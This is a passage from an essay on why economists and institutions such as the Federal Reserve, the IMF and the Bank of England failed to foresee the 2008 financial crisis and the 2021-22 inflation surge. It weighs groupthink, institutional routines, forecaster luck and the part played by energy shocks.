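*Seeing Like the Fed*, by the sociologists Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017), tries to explain why the Federal Open Market Committee was so slow to recognise the danger, even as the financial system approached collapse. It draws on research into framing, which is how people use familiar ideas to decide what a fact means and which facts matter. They found that the committee generally interpreted uncomfortable facts positively and treated anomalies as normal or marginal. Its main frame was macroeconomic theory, which made it hard to connect foreclosures, mortgage-backed securities and the threat to the wider economy.

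Golub and his co-authors put more weight on the Fed's routines. Members gave prepared speeches of about five minutes each instead of debating. Discussion centred on the staff's forecast, the Greenbook, and more than 60% of members' references to it between 2005 and 2007 were supportive. Bernanke and his predecessor, Alan Greenspan, also believed that bubbles were hard to identify and that a central bank could limit the damage after one burst. The mild recession of 2001, which followed a fall in technology shares, seemed to support this view, but people had borrowed much less to buy those shares than they did to buy houses.

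The two explanations overlap, but they suggest different remedies. The Fed needed economists with different training if the problem was theory, but it could have done better with its existing staff if the problem was routine. The transcripts offer some support for the second explanation, because several people did raise the right worries. In March 2008 Eric Rosengren, the president of the Boston Fed, was still suggesting that bank supervisors might attend the committee's meetings. But the doubters seldom considered that the problems they saw could lead to a collapse of the banking system, and a longer debate among people with the same assumptions might have reached the same conclusion.

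The transcripts do not show the outright suppression of dissent associated with groupthink, since members who had doubts voiced them on the record. Members may have kept stronger doubts to themselves, especially since they knew that the Fed would publish what they said. Hansen, McMahon and Prat found that this knowledge had made newer members more inclined to conform. In the transcripts, the committee heard each warning separately, found it interesting and moved on. On 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy, members still saw no need to cut interest rates and left them unchanged.

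### The people who warned

We can test these explanations by looking at the people who warned of the crisis. If shared models caused the failure, these people would probably have used different models, and if specialisation caused it, they would probably have worked across several fields.

VoxEU's *Economists, economics, and the crisis* lists Rajan, Nouriel Roubini of New York University and the BIS economists among those who understood what was coming, and credits Shiller with having long predicted the end of the housing bubble.

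Rajan gave his warning in August 2005, at a conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that celebrated Greenspan's career. He argued that pay in finance encouraged managers to take risks that brought steady profits in most years but, on rare occasions, terrible losses. It also encouraged them to buy what their competitors were buying, since a manager who failed along with everyone else would keep his job. Banks still carried some of the risk of the loans they sold, and if they began to doubt each other's solvency, lending between them could freeze. He thought a catastrophic meltdown had become more likely but was still improbable, and he gave no date. Several prominent economists in the audience dismissed his concerns.

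Rajan's argument used standard economics. Incentives, hidden risks and imitation were familiar topics in finance, and his explanation of herding is close to Scharfstein and Stein's 1990 theory. Mainstream theory therefore did not prevent economists from seeing that banks were fragile, at least if they used the branch that dealt with banks. Rajan was also an outsider among macroeconomists. He was then the IMF's chief economist, and Wallace (2015), in *Finder of Financial Fault Lines*, reports that when he arrived there in 2003, many of his peers thought he had "entered the wrong building". His case fits the argument about specialisation better than the argument about models.

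The BIS economists Claudio Borio and William White had addressed the same conference two years earlier. They argued that stable inflation could give false comfort, because credit and asset prices might rise to dangerous levels without pushing up the price of ordinary goods. This challenged the view that a central bank should concentrate on inflation. Their evidence came mainly from earlier booms and busts rather than from standard macroeconomic models. The BIS works closely with bank regulators, so its economists had more reason than most to think about banks and the economy together.

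The best-known list of successful forecasters comes from *No One Saw This Coming*, a 2009 paper by the Dutch economist Dirk Bezemer. He looked for people who had publicly predicted a property crash leading to a recession, explained their reasoning and given some indication of when it would happen. He found about a dozen, including Roubini, Shiller, the British economist Wynne Godley, the Australian economist Steve Keen and the American investor Peter Schiff. Bezemer concluded that they all distinguished financial wealth from the real economy and tracked debt, much as an accountant would, while the standard models did little of either.

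Part of this finding follows from how he chose his cases. He required each prediction to link a property crash to a recession and explain the link. That is hard to do without mentioning debt. To show that accounting models are better at predicting crises, he would also have needed to look for economists who used them and predicted nothing, or predicted crises that never came. The people on his list also did not all use the same model. Godley relied on detailed national accounts, and Shiller relied on long historical records of prices and on psychology.

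### Foresight or luck

Luck could produce a list of about a dozen successful predictions. Suppose that 15,000 economists and commentators publish opinions about the economy, and at any time one in 1,000 of them is predicting a property crash and a recession for no good reason. When a crash comes, 15 of them will have predicted it. As Rajan says of Shiller's warnings, "There are always naysayers and they are often wrong."

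Several of the successful forecasters also made predictions that proved wrong or very early. In early 2005 Roubini and Brad Setser warned that foreign central banks might soon stop financing the American trade deficit, which would cause a sharp fall in the dollar and a hard landing for the economy in 2005 or 2006. Neither happened in those years, and investors rushed into dollars during the 2008 panic. Godley had been calling American private borrowing unsustainable since 1999. Schiff predicted very high inflation after the crisis, but inflation stayed low for more than a decade.

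The British Academy's claim that many people foresaw the crisis is partly based on warnings about imbalances in the global economy. Besley and Hennessy count these warnings, but many of them were about a collapse of the dollar. Someone who predicted a dollar crisis was right to worry, but for the wrong reason, because the crisis that followed was in banking.

Rajan's reasons proved sounder. He named bankers' incentives, the risks that banks had kept and a freeze in lending between banks, all of which played a part in the crisis two years later. Someone is much less likely to guess all three by chance than to guess "a crash". Roubini's later warning, at the IMF in September 2006, also holds up well, because he expected a housing bust to cause a recession in the United States.

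To judge a forecaster's record, one also needs to know how much more often that person warns before a crisis than at other times. Suppose a crisis starts in 4% of years. One forecaster warns before every crisis, but also in half of all other years. When he warns, the chance of a crisis is

(0.04 × 1) / (0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.5) = 7.7%.

A second forecaster warns before only half of all crises, but in just 5% of other years. When she warns, the chance is

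(0.04 × 0.5) / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.05) = 29%.

The first forecaster can truthfully claim that he has never missed a crisis, yet the second one's warnings are far more useful.

Nobody can estimate these rates from a single crisis. Most people on Bezemer's list have only one success of this size, and he did not collect their false alarms or those of people who never had a success. The BIS came closest to solving this problem. In 2002 Borio and Philip Lowe tested warning signs, such as credit and asset prices far above their trend, on several decades of data from many countries. They counted both the crises that followed these signs and the false alarms. A reader in 2005 could therefore have known roughly how far to trust this kind of warning, but not how far to trust any individual commentator.

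A good record in past data did not make the warning signs reliable afterwards. In 2016 the BIS's measure of excess credit was above its danger level in both China and Canada. Neither country had a banking panic like that of 2008 in the next five years, though China's property market later slumped.

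## How the IMF misjudged the risks before 2008

The IMF had a duty to look for dangers that most economists overlooked. Its surveillance is the closest thing to an audit in these cases, because economists from outside a country examine its economy and report on the risks. Before 2008, however, they largely repeated what the governments and central banks they were reviewing already believed.

Surveillance takes two forms. In bilateral surveillance, a team of IMF economists visits a country, usually every year, questions its officials and writes a report. The IMF's Executive Board, whose 24 directors represent the member governments, then discusses the report. In multilateral surveillance, the IMF assesses the world economy, mainly in the *World Economic Outlook* and the *Global Financial Stability Report*, both published twice a year. In 1999 the IMF and the World Bank also began detailed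 assessments of countries' financial systems, but any country could refuse one. The US government refused one from 2004 to 2007, despite repeated requests.

The countries that the IMF reviews also own it, and the United States has the most votes. This gives the IMF a conflict of interest similar to that of an auditor paid by its clients.

The fullest account of the IMF's failure is *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by its Independent Evaluation Office (IEO). The IEO, created in 2001, works independently of the IMF's management and at arm's length from its board. It examined whether the IMF had noticed the growing weaknesses between 2004 and 2007 and warned about them. It did not expect the IMF to have predicted the date of the crisis.

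The IEO's team read public and confidential documents and interviewed IMF staff, managers and board members, as well as national officials, private financial firms and other international organisations. It treated agreement between its sources as confirmation and discarded outlying views unless it found further support for them. This common method makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because by 2009 and 2010 most of the interviewees had probably heard the same explanations of the crisis. Three background papers with the same main title as the evaluation supply much of the detail. Banerji (2010) covers the world economy, Dhar (2010) the United States and Wagner (2010) a wider group of member countries.

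### What the IMF told its members

In June 2006, as American house prices peaked, the IMF was reassured that many different investors shared the risk of unusual new mortgages. Dhar found no analysis of subprime lending in the US reviews before 2007, although subprime mortgages were the riskiest and fastest-growing home loans. In the 2007 report, the IMF called the core banks sound and wrote that "systemic risks appear low". It completed the report on 11 July, and its board discussed it on 27 July. In August, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds with subprime investments.

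The IMF had tested whether the largest American banks could withstand a property slump. In 2006 it estimated that a slump would hurt their profits but lower their capital, which absorbs losses, by only about one percentage point, from an average of more than 11% of their risk-weighted assets. The test covered only the loans that banks had kept. It left out their mortgage securities because the IMF assumed the banks could sell these at face value if necessary, but buyers disappeared when the crisis came.

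A year later the IMF cited a measure of banks' soundness, based on market prices, that had improved at the most important institutions. But the improvement partly reflected investors' optimism. When investors are too confident, bank shares are expensive and their prices steady, so a measure of this kind makes the banks look safe.

In its 2006 report on Britain, the IMF called the country's banking system one of the strongest among advanced economies. It also mentioned the risk that banks relied increasingly on borrowing from financial markets instead of on customers' deposits. This weakness brought down the mortgage lender Northern Rock the following year. Iceland's banks had grown from about the size of the country's annual output in 2003 to almost ten times that size. In its 2007 review, the IMF called Iceland's prospects "enviable" and worried mainly about overheating. The IMF also told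 Canada that its cautious banks earned lower returns than American ones.

The IMF's surveillance of Switzerland was better. In 2007 its staff raised concerns about the high debts and foreign exposure of the country's two largest banks, though the main report for that year played down the danger to the system as a whole.

The April 2007 *World Economic Outlook* predicted continued strong global growth and judged that risks had declined since September 2006. The IMF worried mainly about a collapse of the dollar, as Roubini and Setser had in 2005, but this did not happen.

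### Warnings from inside

IMF economists and board members raised many of the right concerns. Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, gave his 2005 warning in a personal capacity, and the IMF put the speech on its website. Yet the IEO found that the speech had no influence on the IMF's work programme or main publications. Most staff thought such a crisis unlikely, and some told the evaluators that other parts of the IMF resented Rajan for taking the lead on financial matters.

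In 2006 a team of IMF financial experts wrote a background paper for talks among the largest economies. They warned that a large fall in house prices could greatly increase defaults and that banks in several countries had invested in American mortgage securities. They added that nobody knew where the risk had ended up, so losses could spread in unexpected ways. The IEO found no follow-up to this paper either.

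Some directors on the IMF's board also had doubts. In spring 2005 one called the favourable outlook "the calm before the storm". Another pointed out in 2006 that hedge funds might owe banks money on the same securities that the banks had supposedly got rid of, so the banks might still bear the risk. According to the IEO, most of the staff who reviewed the *Global Financial Stability Report* that year, along with management and many directors, did not accept its conclusion that financial innovation was making banks more resilient. In internal memoranda and board minutes, Banerji found repeated complaints that the IMF's main publications were too optimistic.

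Readers could easily miss the doubts that did appear in print. The *Global Financial Stability Report* mentioned many of the relevant risks, but in general terms and without estimating how bad they might be. National officials complained of a "laundry list of warnings, with no prioritization". Many admitted they had time to read only the summaries, which were reassuring.

### The IEO's diagnosis

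The IEO blamed groupthink above all, by which it meant the tendency of similar, close-knit people to think within one set of ideas without challenging its premises. This covers people who suppress their doubts, but also people who sincerely share a mistaken belief and may have no doubts.

Most IMF staff were macroeconomists who trusted market discipline to keep banks out of serious trouble. Wagner calls the IMF a "monoculture of macroeconomists" and repeats the criticism that many of them came from a small group of American and British universities, though she gives no figures. In a staff survey for a separate IEO evaluation of the IMF's research, about three-quarters or more said they seldom or never did research with colleagues in other departments or with outsiders.

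Common training is evidence of a shared blind spot, but the survey also found evidence of pressure to agree. A majority of respondents said that their research and its conclusions had to be in line with the IMF's views. Academics and national officials had a similar impression of the research, according to Duck of Minerva's *Groupthink at the IMF?* (2011).

The IEO also found that staff deferred to the governments, central banks and regulators of large member countries. It called this intellectual capture and wrote that staff were sometimes "in awe of" these authorities. The Federal Reserve had more economists who knew the US economy than the IMF did, and better access to data on US banks. Dhar reports that some IMF staff were unsure what they could add, and that some thought challenging the Fed's analysis would take far too much work.

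Such deference defeats the purpose of a second opinion, because if the IMF bases its view of American banks on the Fed's, it repeats the Fed's mistakes. But the IMF criticised the US budget deficit year after year, so its staff were willing to disagree with Washington at least on subjects they knew well.

A third problem was the belief that financial crises happened in poorer countries. In 2001 the IMF started a regular exercise to identify emerging economies at risk of a crisis. In September 2007 it rated every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF loan programme as moderately or highly vulnerable. Some senior staff and directors had suggested in 2003 and 2004 that the exercise should include rich countries. Some senior staff told the IEO that informing those countries' governments would have been uncomfortable.

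In 2009 IMF staff applied a new version of the exercise to data available in 2006, and it showed a high risk of crisis in the United States, Britain and Iceland. The designers already knew which countries had got into trouble, so this was not a fair test of whether an earlier version would have worked.

A comparison between countries is more convincing. The same unit of the IMF's European department covered Ireland and Britain, which both had housing booms, but it raised concerns about banks' exposure to property only in Ireland. The IMF also clearly warned emerging economies with rapid credit growth, sometimes based on poorer data. A lack of suitable theory or data cannot easily explain this difference, because the IMF could see the danger elsewhere. But staff may have trusted British and American regulators more, or they may have been afraid to offend them, and the comparison cannot show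 which.

Poor communication between departments kept warnings from reaching the people who needed them. In the research survey, almost half of the respondents who worked on particular countries said they seldom or never used the *Global Financial Stability Report*, compared with a fifth for the *World Economic Outlook*. More than 60% of respondents saw little incentive to share knowledge about countries with others at the IMF. Departments reviewed each other's drafts, but so late that the authors had already made up their minds and changed as little as possible.

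Finally, staff saw disagreement as a risk to their careers. Several senior staff members said strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", while nobody suffered for an optimistic assessment that proved wrong. Scharfstein and Stein described the same incentives for managers. In October 2009, one of the departments whose countries were hit hardest surveyed its own staff, and just under half of its economists agreed that others listened to their ideas and opinions. Without results from before the crisis or from similar organisations, it is hard to know whether this is unusually low.

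The evidence of direct political pressure is mixed. Staff reported none from the United States, but some said officials in other large rich countries had pushed them to tone down criticism. According to Wagner, governments reportedly got some team leaders removed. Such cases were few, but staff throughout the IMF knew about them and could censor themselves without further pressure. In another IEO survey, 86% of officials from large emerging economies said surveillance served the interests of the IMF's largest shareholders.

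The IEO admits that its ranking of these causes is subjective, and its background papers differ. Wagner, who studied reports on individual countries, ranks weak analysis, including groupthink, first and poor incentives well below it. Banerji, who studied the global publications, gives more weight to a culture that discouraged dissent. Both could be right about the documents they studied. The reports on the United States showed little alarm, while the drafts of the global publications drew many objections that had little effect on the final message.

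### The staff's reply

In their formal response of January 2011, IMF staff accepted that they had failed to warn of the crisis and broadly agreed with the IEO's recommendations, but they disputed much of its explanation. They wrote that groupthink was "as much a description as an explanation". They thought the IEO should have looked harder at whether staff had considered opposing views but found the contrary evidence more convincing. They said they had mentioned many of the weaknesses in Britain and the United States but misjudged their importance, and they accused the IEO of quoting their reports selectively.

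This objection is serious because, in hindsight, a group that weighed the evidence fairly and got it wrong looks much like one that never considered it. Dhar acknowledges that his paper compares the IMF with the most perceptive outside analysts and leaves out those who were wrong, which makes his conclusions harsher. The IMF's growth forecasts also nearly matched those of private forecasters, who did not work under its rules or answer to its shareholders. The IMF's internal culture is therefore a poor explanation for why most of its staff did not expect a crisis, though it better explains why the doubts some of them had made so little difference.

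Staff also pointed out that the people whom the IEO praised for their foresight were macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities. That is a weak defence of uniform training. If nine in ten prominent economists have this background, about nine in ten of those who give a correct warning will have it too, even if training has no effect on foresight. But the staff's point does suggest that hiring people with different degrees might not be enough.

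The two sides disagreed most clearly about data. Staff argued that they could not have known whether new securities were spreading risk or concentrating it, because they lacked figures on banks' hidden exposures and regulators would not share what they had. The IEO had already pointed out that missing data did not stop the IMF from praising these securities, and that in April 2008 the IMF estimated that losses could reach about $1 trillion without access to new data. By then, however, market events had begun to show where the losses were. The lack of data could excuse the IMF for not knowing how large the danger was, but it did not justify assuring members that the danger was small.

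The staff's other main concern was false alarms. The IEO wanted the IMF to err more often on the side of stressing risks, and staff feared that this would produce routine lists of dangers that governments would learn to ignore. Officials already complained about such lists. Stressing risks more would help only if the IMF also explained which risks mattered most and how likely they were.

### Reforms and what came of them

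The IMF had begun to change before the evaluation appeared. It extended its vulnerability exercise to rich countries and started an early warning exercise to study unlikely but very damaging events. It runs the early warning exercise twice a year with the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. In September 2010 the IMF's executive board made regular assessments of financial stability compulsory for the 25 most important financial sectors, so the United States could no longer refuse one. Departments also began to comment on each other's plans earlier, when authors could still change their minds.

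The IEO had proposed a separate risk unit that would report directly to management. Staff replied that the early warning exercise already did this job, and a number of directors agreed. The Managing Director was more open to letting outside experts, including known critics, comment on staff reports before the board discussed them.

Most of these reforms give the IMF more ways to look for risks. It is harder to tell whether they make it easier for an economist to disagree with her manager or with a powerful government. Ruben Lamdany, the IEO's deputy director, co-led the 2011 evaluation. His paper *Crisis Prevention and Management*, based on a talk in February 2014, reported a widespread perception that the IMF's performance had improved. But he found it unclear whether the IMF had any procedure to ensure that it heard contrarian views on financial risks, or whether its assessments of large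 rich countries would be consistently frank.

Some national officials told the IMF's evaluators that it now produced more risk studies than they could absorb. Lamdany writes that they also suspected so many separate exercises meant departments still worked apart. In September 2011 and again in April 2012, the IMF combined its global warnings in a single report, partly in response to the evaluation, but it had published no more of these reports by the time he wrote.

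Earlier reviews give reason for caution about such reforms. In 1999, outside evaluators urged the IMF's leaders to support staff who gave frank advice and to counter conformity by hiring people with more varied experience. A 2005 review recommended that departments stop working in isolation. Lamdany writes that some past reforms stalled once the crisis that prompted them was over.

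## The inflation forecasts of 2021 and 2022

Economists' next large shared error after 2008 was about inflation, which nearly all forecasters had expected to rise only slightly and briefly. Consumer prices in most rich countries had risen slowly for years, but they began to rise much faster in 2021, as economies reopened after the pandemic. In 2022 inflation passed 9% in the United States, 10% in the euro area and 11% in Britain.

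### What forecasters expected

Federal Reserve policymakers publish their individual forecasts four times a year. In June 2021, the *Summary of Economic Projections* (2021) put their median forecast of inflation for the year to the end of 2022 at 2.1%. Even the highest of the 18 forecasts was 2.5%.

Forecasters in Europe were just as calm. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) notes that in August 2021 the Bank expected inflation to peak at 4.0% that winter and then return gradually to the 2% target. The European Central Bank's staff predicted 1.5% for 2022, and the private economists in its survey predicted 1.3%, according to the Debrecen Sun's *Results of the ECB Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2021). The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023) reports that the forecasts outside economists gave the Bank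 of England in early 2021 averaged below 2% for each of the next two years.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | Period | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve policymakers | June 2021 | Year to end of 2022 | 2.1% | About 6% |
| Bank of England | August 2021 | Year to end of 2022 | 2.6% | 10.8% |
| Outside forecasters, UK | February 2021 | Year to early 2022 | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Outside forecasters, UK | February 2021 | Year to early 2023 | 1.8% | 10.1% |
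| European Central Bank staff | June 2021 | 2022 | 1.5% | 8.4% |
| Private forecasters, euro area | Spring 2021 | 2022 | 1.3% | 8.4% |

Some private forecasters in the United States expected slightly more inflation than the Fed did. Rockeman and Yoo (2021) reported in *U.S. inflation expectations build in June survey of economists* that the 77 economists in a Bloomberg survey thought inflation would stay above 3% until March 2022. Inflation in March 2022 was 8.5%.

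The former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke compared six central banks' inflation forecasts in his 2024 review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*. Their typical error a year ahead was between 0.4 and 1.0 percentage points from 2015 to 2019, and between 3.1 and 5.0 points from spring 2021 to autumn 2023. The Bank of England's errors for British inflation had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the private consensus, so the two together were worth about 1.02 independent forecasts.

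The Bank and outside forecasters disagreed more about economic growth than about inflation. For a time in 2021, the Bank overestimated growth while outside forecasters underestimated it, because they had different views about how the economy would reopen.

The SPF shows that the error persisted in the United States. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2021 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2021), the panel doubled its forecast of annualized inflation for the current quarter from 2.6% to 5.2%. It made a similar correction in each of the next three surveys. The table's figures for early 2022 come from MNI's *Forecasters Increase Inflation Views* and those for the following quarter from the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022).

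| Quarter | Forecast three months earlier | Forecast during the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2021 | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| October to December 2021 | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| January to March 2022 | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| April to June 2022 | 3.8% | 7.1% |

Inflation turned out higher than even the second forecast all four times. The panel kept accepting that inflation was high but expecting it to drop sharply within three months. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 helps explain the last correction, but the first three came before the invasion.

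### Why they expected inflation to fall

Most forecasters blamed inflation in 2021 on shortages that they thought would soon end. People who could not travel or eat out had bought goods instead, and factories and ports were struggling to keep up. The Bank of England called above-target inflation "transitory" in August 2021, and the Fed used the same word from April to November. For a while, the data supported this view. Eggertsson and Kohn (2023), in *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s*, show that a measure of US inflation without food, energy, housing and used cars seemed to peak in mid-summer, but it began rising again in September.

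Forecasters also trusted that expectations were anchored, meaning that people would keep expecting inflation near the target whatever the latest figures were. Firms and workers would then have no reason to build a temporary price rise into next year's prices and wages. Long-term expectations in the United States did stay close to 2%. Eggertsson and Kohn think this success may have encouraged the belief that inflation would fall without much action. Many forecasting models also assume that inflation returns to target. The economist Stephen King told the Lords committee that this "sounds like an Alice in Wonderland argument", since the Bank was in effect forecasting 2% because its target was 2%.

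The third belief concerned the Phillips curve, the relationship between unemployment and inflation. When workers are scarce, wages and prices tend to rise faster, but by 2020 many policymakers thought this effect was very weak. Recent experience supported this view. In December 2015 the Fed raised interest rates because unemployment had fallen to 5%, close to the lowest level its policymakers thought sustainable. Unemployment then fell to 3.7% by July 2019, yet inflation was still below 2%.

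In March 2021 US unemployment was 6.1%, so few people saw a shortage of workers coming. But there were already 0.88 job vacancies for every unemployed person that month, compared with an average of 0.63 from 1993 to 2008. The ratio passed 1 in May and had passed 2 by March 2022. Robert Kaplan, the president of the Dallas Fed, warned in May 2021 that the labour market was much tighter than the usual measures suggested, but Eggertsson and Kohn find little sign that he influenced the committee's public position.

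The vacancy figures are evidence of a blind spot, since anyone could have used them at the time. But the employment rate was also a reasonable guide. Among people of prime working age, it was 76.9% in March 2021, well below the 80.5% of early 2020.

Benigno and Eggertsson, in *It's Baaack*, argue that the Phillips curve is nearly flat while workers are plentiful and becomes steep when vacancies outnumber the unemployed. Vacancies had rarely exceeded unemployment in the United States outside wartime, so economists who estimated the curve from the previous few decades saw almost only its flat part. They could have made the same mistake even if each had worked carefully and independently.

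### Warnings about stimulus and money

The best-known dissenter was Lawrence Summers, a Harvard economist and former US Treasury secretary. In February 2021, while Congress was considering President Biden's $1.9 trillion American Rescue Plan, Summers compared the extra spending with the gap between what the economy was producing and what it could produce. The gap was about $50 billion a month and shrinking, while the plan alone would add about $150 billion a month. He reasoned that if spending rose by three times the gap, much of the excess would raise prices.

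Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, made a similar calculation the same month. He added that households had built up about $1.6 trillion in savings during the pandemic and might now spend them. He also doubted that inflation expectations would stay anchored if the economy overheated. Other economists replied that these savings were little more than 1% of household wealth and might not lead to much extra spending.

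In March 2021, Summers gave a one-in-three chance each to rising inflation and possible stagflation, a sharp slowdown caused by the Fed, and fast growth without much inflation.

Monetarists, who explain inflation by growth in the quantity of money, had started warning earlier. Their argument begins with an identity:

M × V = P × Y,

where M is the quantity of money, V is how often people spend it in a year, P is the price level and Y is output. If M rises by 13%, and V and Y end up where they started, prices must rise by 13%. In Britain, the annual growth of money, including bank deposits, went from 4.8% in January 2020 to 13.4% at the end of that year, largely because the Bank of England was buying government bonds with newly created money.

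In *The wrong kind of groupthink* (The Critic, 2024), the British monetarist Tim Congdon recalls predicting in spring 2020 that newly created money would first push up share and house prices, and that consumer inflation might then reach double digits in 2022 or 2023. British inflation reached double digits in 2022.

Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, told the Lords committee that the Bank had considered money growth. Deposits had risen quickly but lending to households and companies had not, which suggested that people were saving the money. King answered that spending per pound of money (V) had collapsed during the lockdowns and then surged when they ended. The identity cannot settle this disagreement, because it is true whatever V does. To forecast inflation, a monetarist also has to predict when people will start to spend what they have saved.

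### Which warnings held up

Summers and Blanchard were right about the danger of high US inflation, but less clearly right about its cause. They expected heavy spending to make workers scarce and so drive up wages and prices. In a 2023 study, Blanchard and Bernanke found that the tight labour market explained little of the first phase of the surge, when energy, food and shortages mattered more. The labour market became more important as inflation persisted.

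The stimulus could still be to blame, because heavy spending can cause shortages and raise commodity prices without first raising wages. Eggertsson and Kohn also note that Blanchard and Bernanke's method let the labour market affect prices only through wages. *How Much Did Macroeconomic Policy Matter?* (Beckworth and Horan, 2025) concludes that total demand explains most of the US surge. But US stimulus cannot fully explain inflation elsewhere, and inflation rose higher in the euro area than in the United States.

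Summers was much less accurate about how inflation would fall. In June 2022 he said that bringing it under control would take five years of unemployment above 5%, or one year at 10%. That summer, he, Blanchard and a co-author argued that vacancies were unlikely to fall much without a large rise in unemployment. Over the following year, US inflation fell from about 9% to about 3%, and unemployment stayed below 4%.

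A bent Phillips curve would explain both the rise in inflation and its painless fall, since inflation could drop quickly as job vacancies disappeared, before many people lost their jobs. But Benigno and Eggertsson developed their model after the surge, so its fit to those years is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would have been.

The economists who had called inflation transitory were partly right, because shortages did ease and inflation fell. But they had expected the fall to take months, and it took two years. The Fed also raised interest rates by more than five percentage points, so nobody knows how far inflation would have fallen without the increases. Paul Krugman, who in May 2021 had dismissed talk of money growth as "an infestation of monetary cockroaches", admitted in July 2022 that he had been wrong about inflation.

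Monetarists have a good claim to have been right for their stated reason. Congdon gave a mechanism, a rough size and a rough date two years ahead. The US money supply then shrank, and inflation fell, as his theory implies. The theory was less accurate about output. Steve Hanke of Johns Hopkins University had also predicted the inflation from money growth, but he then used the slowdown in money to predict a severe US recession in 2023, which never came. Some economists had also warned of high inflation when the Fed began buying bonds after 2008, but inflation stayed low. Congdon answers that bank deposits grew slowly in those years, so his version of the theory did not predict high inflation.

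### How much of the error was energy

No forecaster in 2021 had included a war in Ukraine. If the resulting rise in energy prices explains the error, the forecasters suffered a common shock and deserve little blame.

Bank of England staff tried to measure this by taking the August 2021 forecast and adding the energy prices that followed. At its worst, in late 2022, the original forecast was 8.2 percentage points too low. Energy accounts for about four of those points. Other global prices, such as those of imported goods, account for almost one more under the Bank's usual assumptions about how import costs affect prices in British shops.

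Staff attribute a further two points to firms passing on these costs faster and more fully than usual. This part is harder to excuse as bad luck, because although the Bank had not foreseen the higher import prices, its models were also wrong about how firms would respond to them. Staff may also have overstated how much of the error came from energy prices, since they made that estimate with a model they had improved after the surge. A forecaster who knew future energy prices in August 2021 would still have had to use the models of the time.

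The energy shock also began before the war. British wholesale gas prices rose by more than 600% in the year to January 2022, the month before the invasion. The Bank's forecasters had, as usual, based their gas price assumptions on futures markets, so energy traders had missed the rise too. In the United States, consumer price inflation had reached 7.9% by February 2022, when the war had hardly begun to affect it.

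Energy prices explain even less of the forecast errors after inflation peaked. The Bank's forecasts since August 2021 underpredicted British inflation two years later by an average of nearly two percentage points, and wage growth by nearly three. Energy prices fell faster than the Bank had assumed in several of these forecasts, which should have made inflation lower than predicted. Bank staff think that workers won higher pay to make up for past price rises and that firms then raised prices again. In an adaptation of Blanchard and Bernanke's model, this effect accounts for nearly one percentage point of inflation in late 2023.

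The errors therefore seem to have had two causes. An unforeseeable shock raised the peak considerably, especially in Britain, and forecasters shared a misunderstanding of how inflation spreads, which made their later forecasts too low. Few of the later forecasts are fully independent tests, because they cover overlapping periods.

### Whether more disagreement would have helped

The Lords committee, an all-party group in Britain's upper house, thought members of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) had disagreed too little. From March 2020 until November 2021, all the MPC's members voted to keep the Bank's interest rate at 0.1%, while inflation rose from 1.5% to 5.1%. The Lords recommended hiring and appointing people with more varied economic views, and publishing analysis of the money supply.

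Their witnesses disagreed about the diagnosis. David Aikman of King's College London said that most recruits arrived with similar degrees and similar ideas about how the economy works. The columnist Martin Wolf suspected that nobody at the Bank in 2020 had any experience of high inflation. Charles Goodhart, a former MPC member, thought the Bank had more diverse views than almost any other central bank. Ricardo Reis of the London School of Economics said the MPC's divided votes "pretty clearly" ruled out strong groupthink.

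The divided votes on interest rates that Reis had in mind mostly came after November 2021, when inflation was already high. But Andy Haldane, the Bank's chief economist, had dissented in May and June 2021 by voting to buy fewer bonds, and Michael Saunders did the same in August. The Lords committee's membership may also have influenced its report, since its members included Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank who had criticised central banks for neglecting money.

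Donald Kohn, a former vice-chair of the Fed and later a policymaker at the Bank of England, made a similar criticism in The Star's *Kohn*, saying that central banks need to break the hold of Keynesian economics and that groupthink may have been partly responsible for their slow response. He and Eggertsson also questioned why no voting member of the Fed's interest-rate committee dissented between September 2020 and June 2022. Lacker (2024) points out in *Changing Governance Practices Seem to Have Reduced the Diversity of Views* that James Bullard of the St Louis Fed did dissent in March 2022, because he wanted a larger rate increase.

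Lacker, a former president of the Richmond Fed, found that dissents had fallen from about 0.7 per meeting under the two previous chairs to 0.31 under Jerome Powell. He conjectures that the Fed's board in Washington had begun to steer the choice of regional presidents towards people who shared its views, and that members felt less free to disagree in public.

Such pressures inside central banks cannot easily explain why private forecasters made almost the same errors. Bernanke says the MPC tolerates public dissent more than the Fed or the European Central Bank (ECB) does, yet its inflation forecasts were only slightly better than the ECB's. More open disagreement may still have led the Bank of England to act earlier. It raised rates in December 2021, three months before the Fed and seven months before the ECB.

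Congdon rejects the complaint about groupthink for a different reason. He points out that physicists agree about Boyle's law and nobody thinks they should appoint a dissenter. He thinks the trouble with central bankers is that the theory they share is wrong. This is a fair objection to diversity for its own sake. But when economists still dispute which theory is right, a committee whose members all hold the same theory has no internal check if that theory is wrong.

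### The Federal Reserve's promise to wait

Eggertsson and Kohn put more weight on commitments that the Fed made in 2020, when its policymakers worried that inflation was too low. In August the Fed announced that it would make up for past low inflation by aiming for inflation moderately above 2% for some time. It also said it would no longer respond when employment seemed too high, only when it was too low. In September it promised to keep interest rates near zero until inflation was on course to exceed 2% and employment had reached its maximum.

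Both conditions had to be met, so the promise set no limit on inflation while policymakers still thought more people could find work. In December 2021, inflation excluding food and energy was 4.8% and there were 1.6 vacancies for every unemployed person, but the committee still judged that employment had further to rise. The statement included an escape clause, but the Fed never used it. Powell later said he probably would not make such a promise again.

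This account explains the Fed's delay better than it explains the forecasts, which were just as wrong in countries whose central banks had made no such promise. Eggertsson and Kohn think faster action would have lowered the peak somewhat and allowed the Fed to raise rates more gradually, but they do not claim it would have prevented the surge. They also acknowledge that their approach, which looks for ways the policy could have contributed, overstates the policy's importance.

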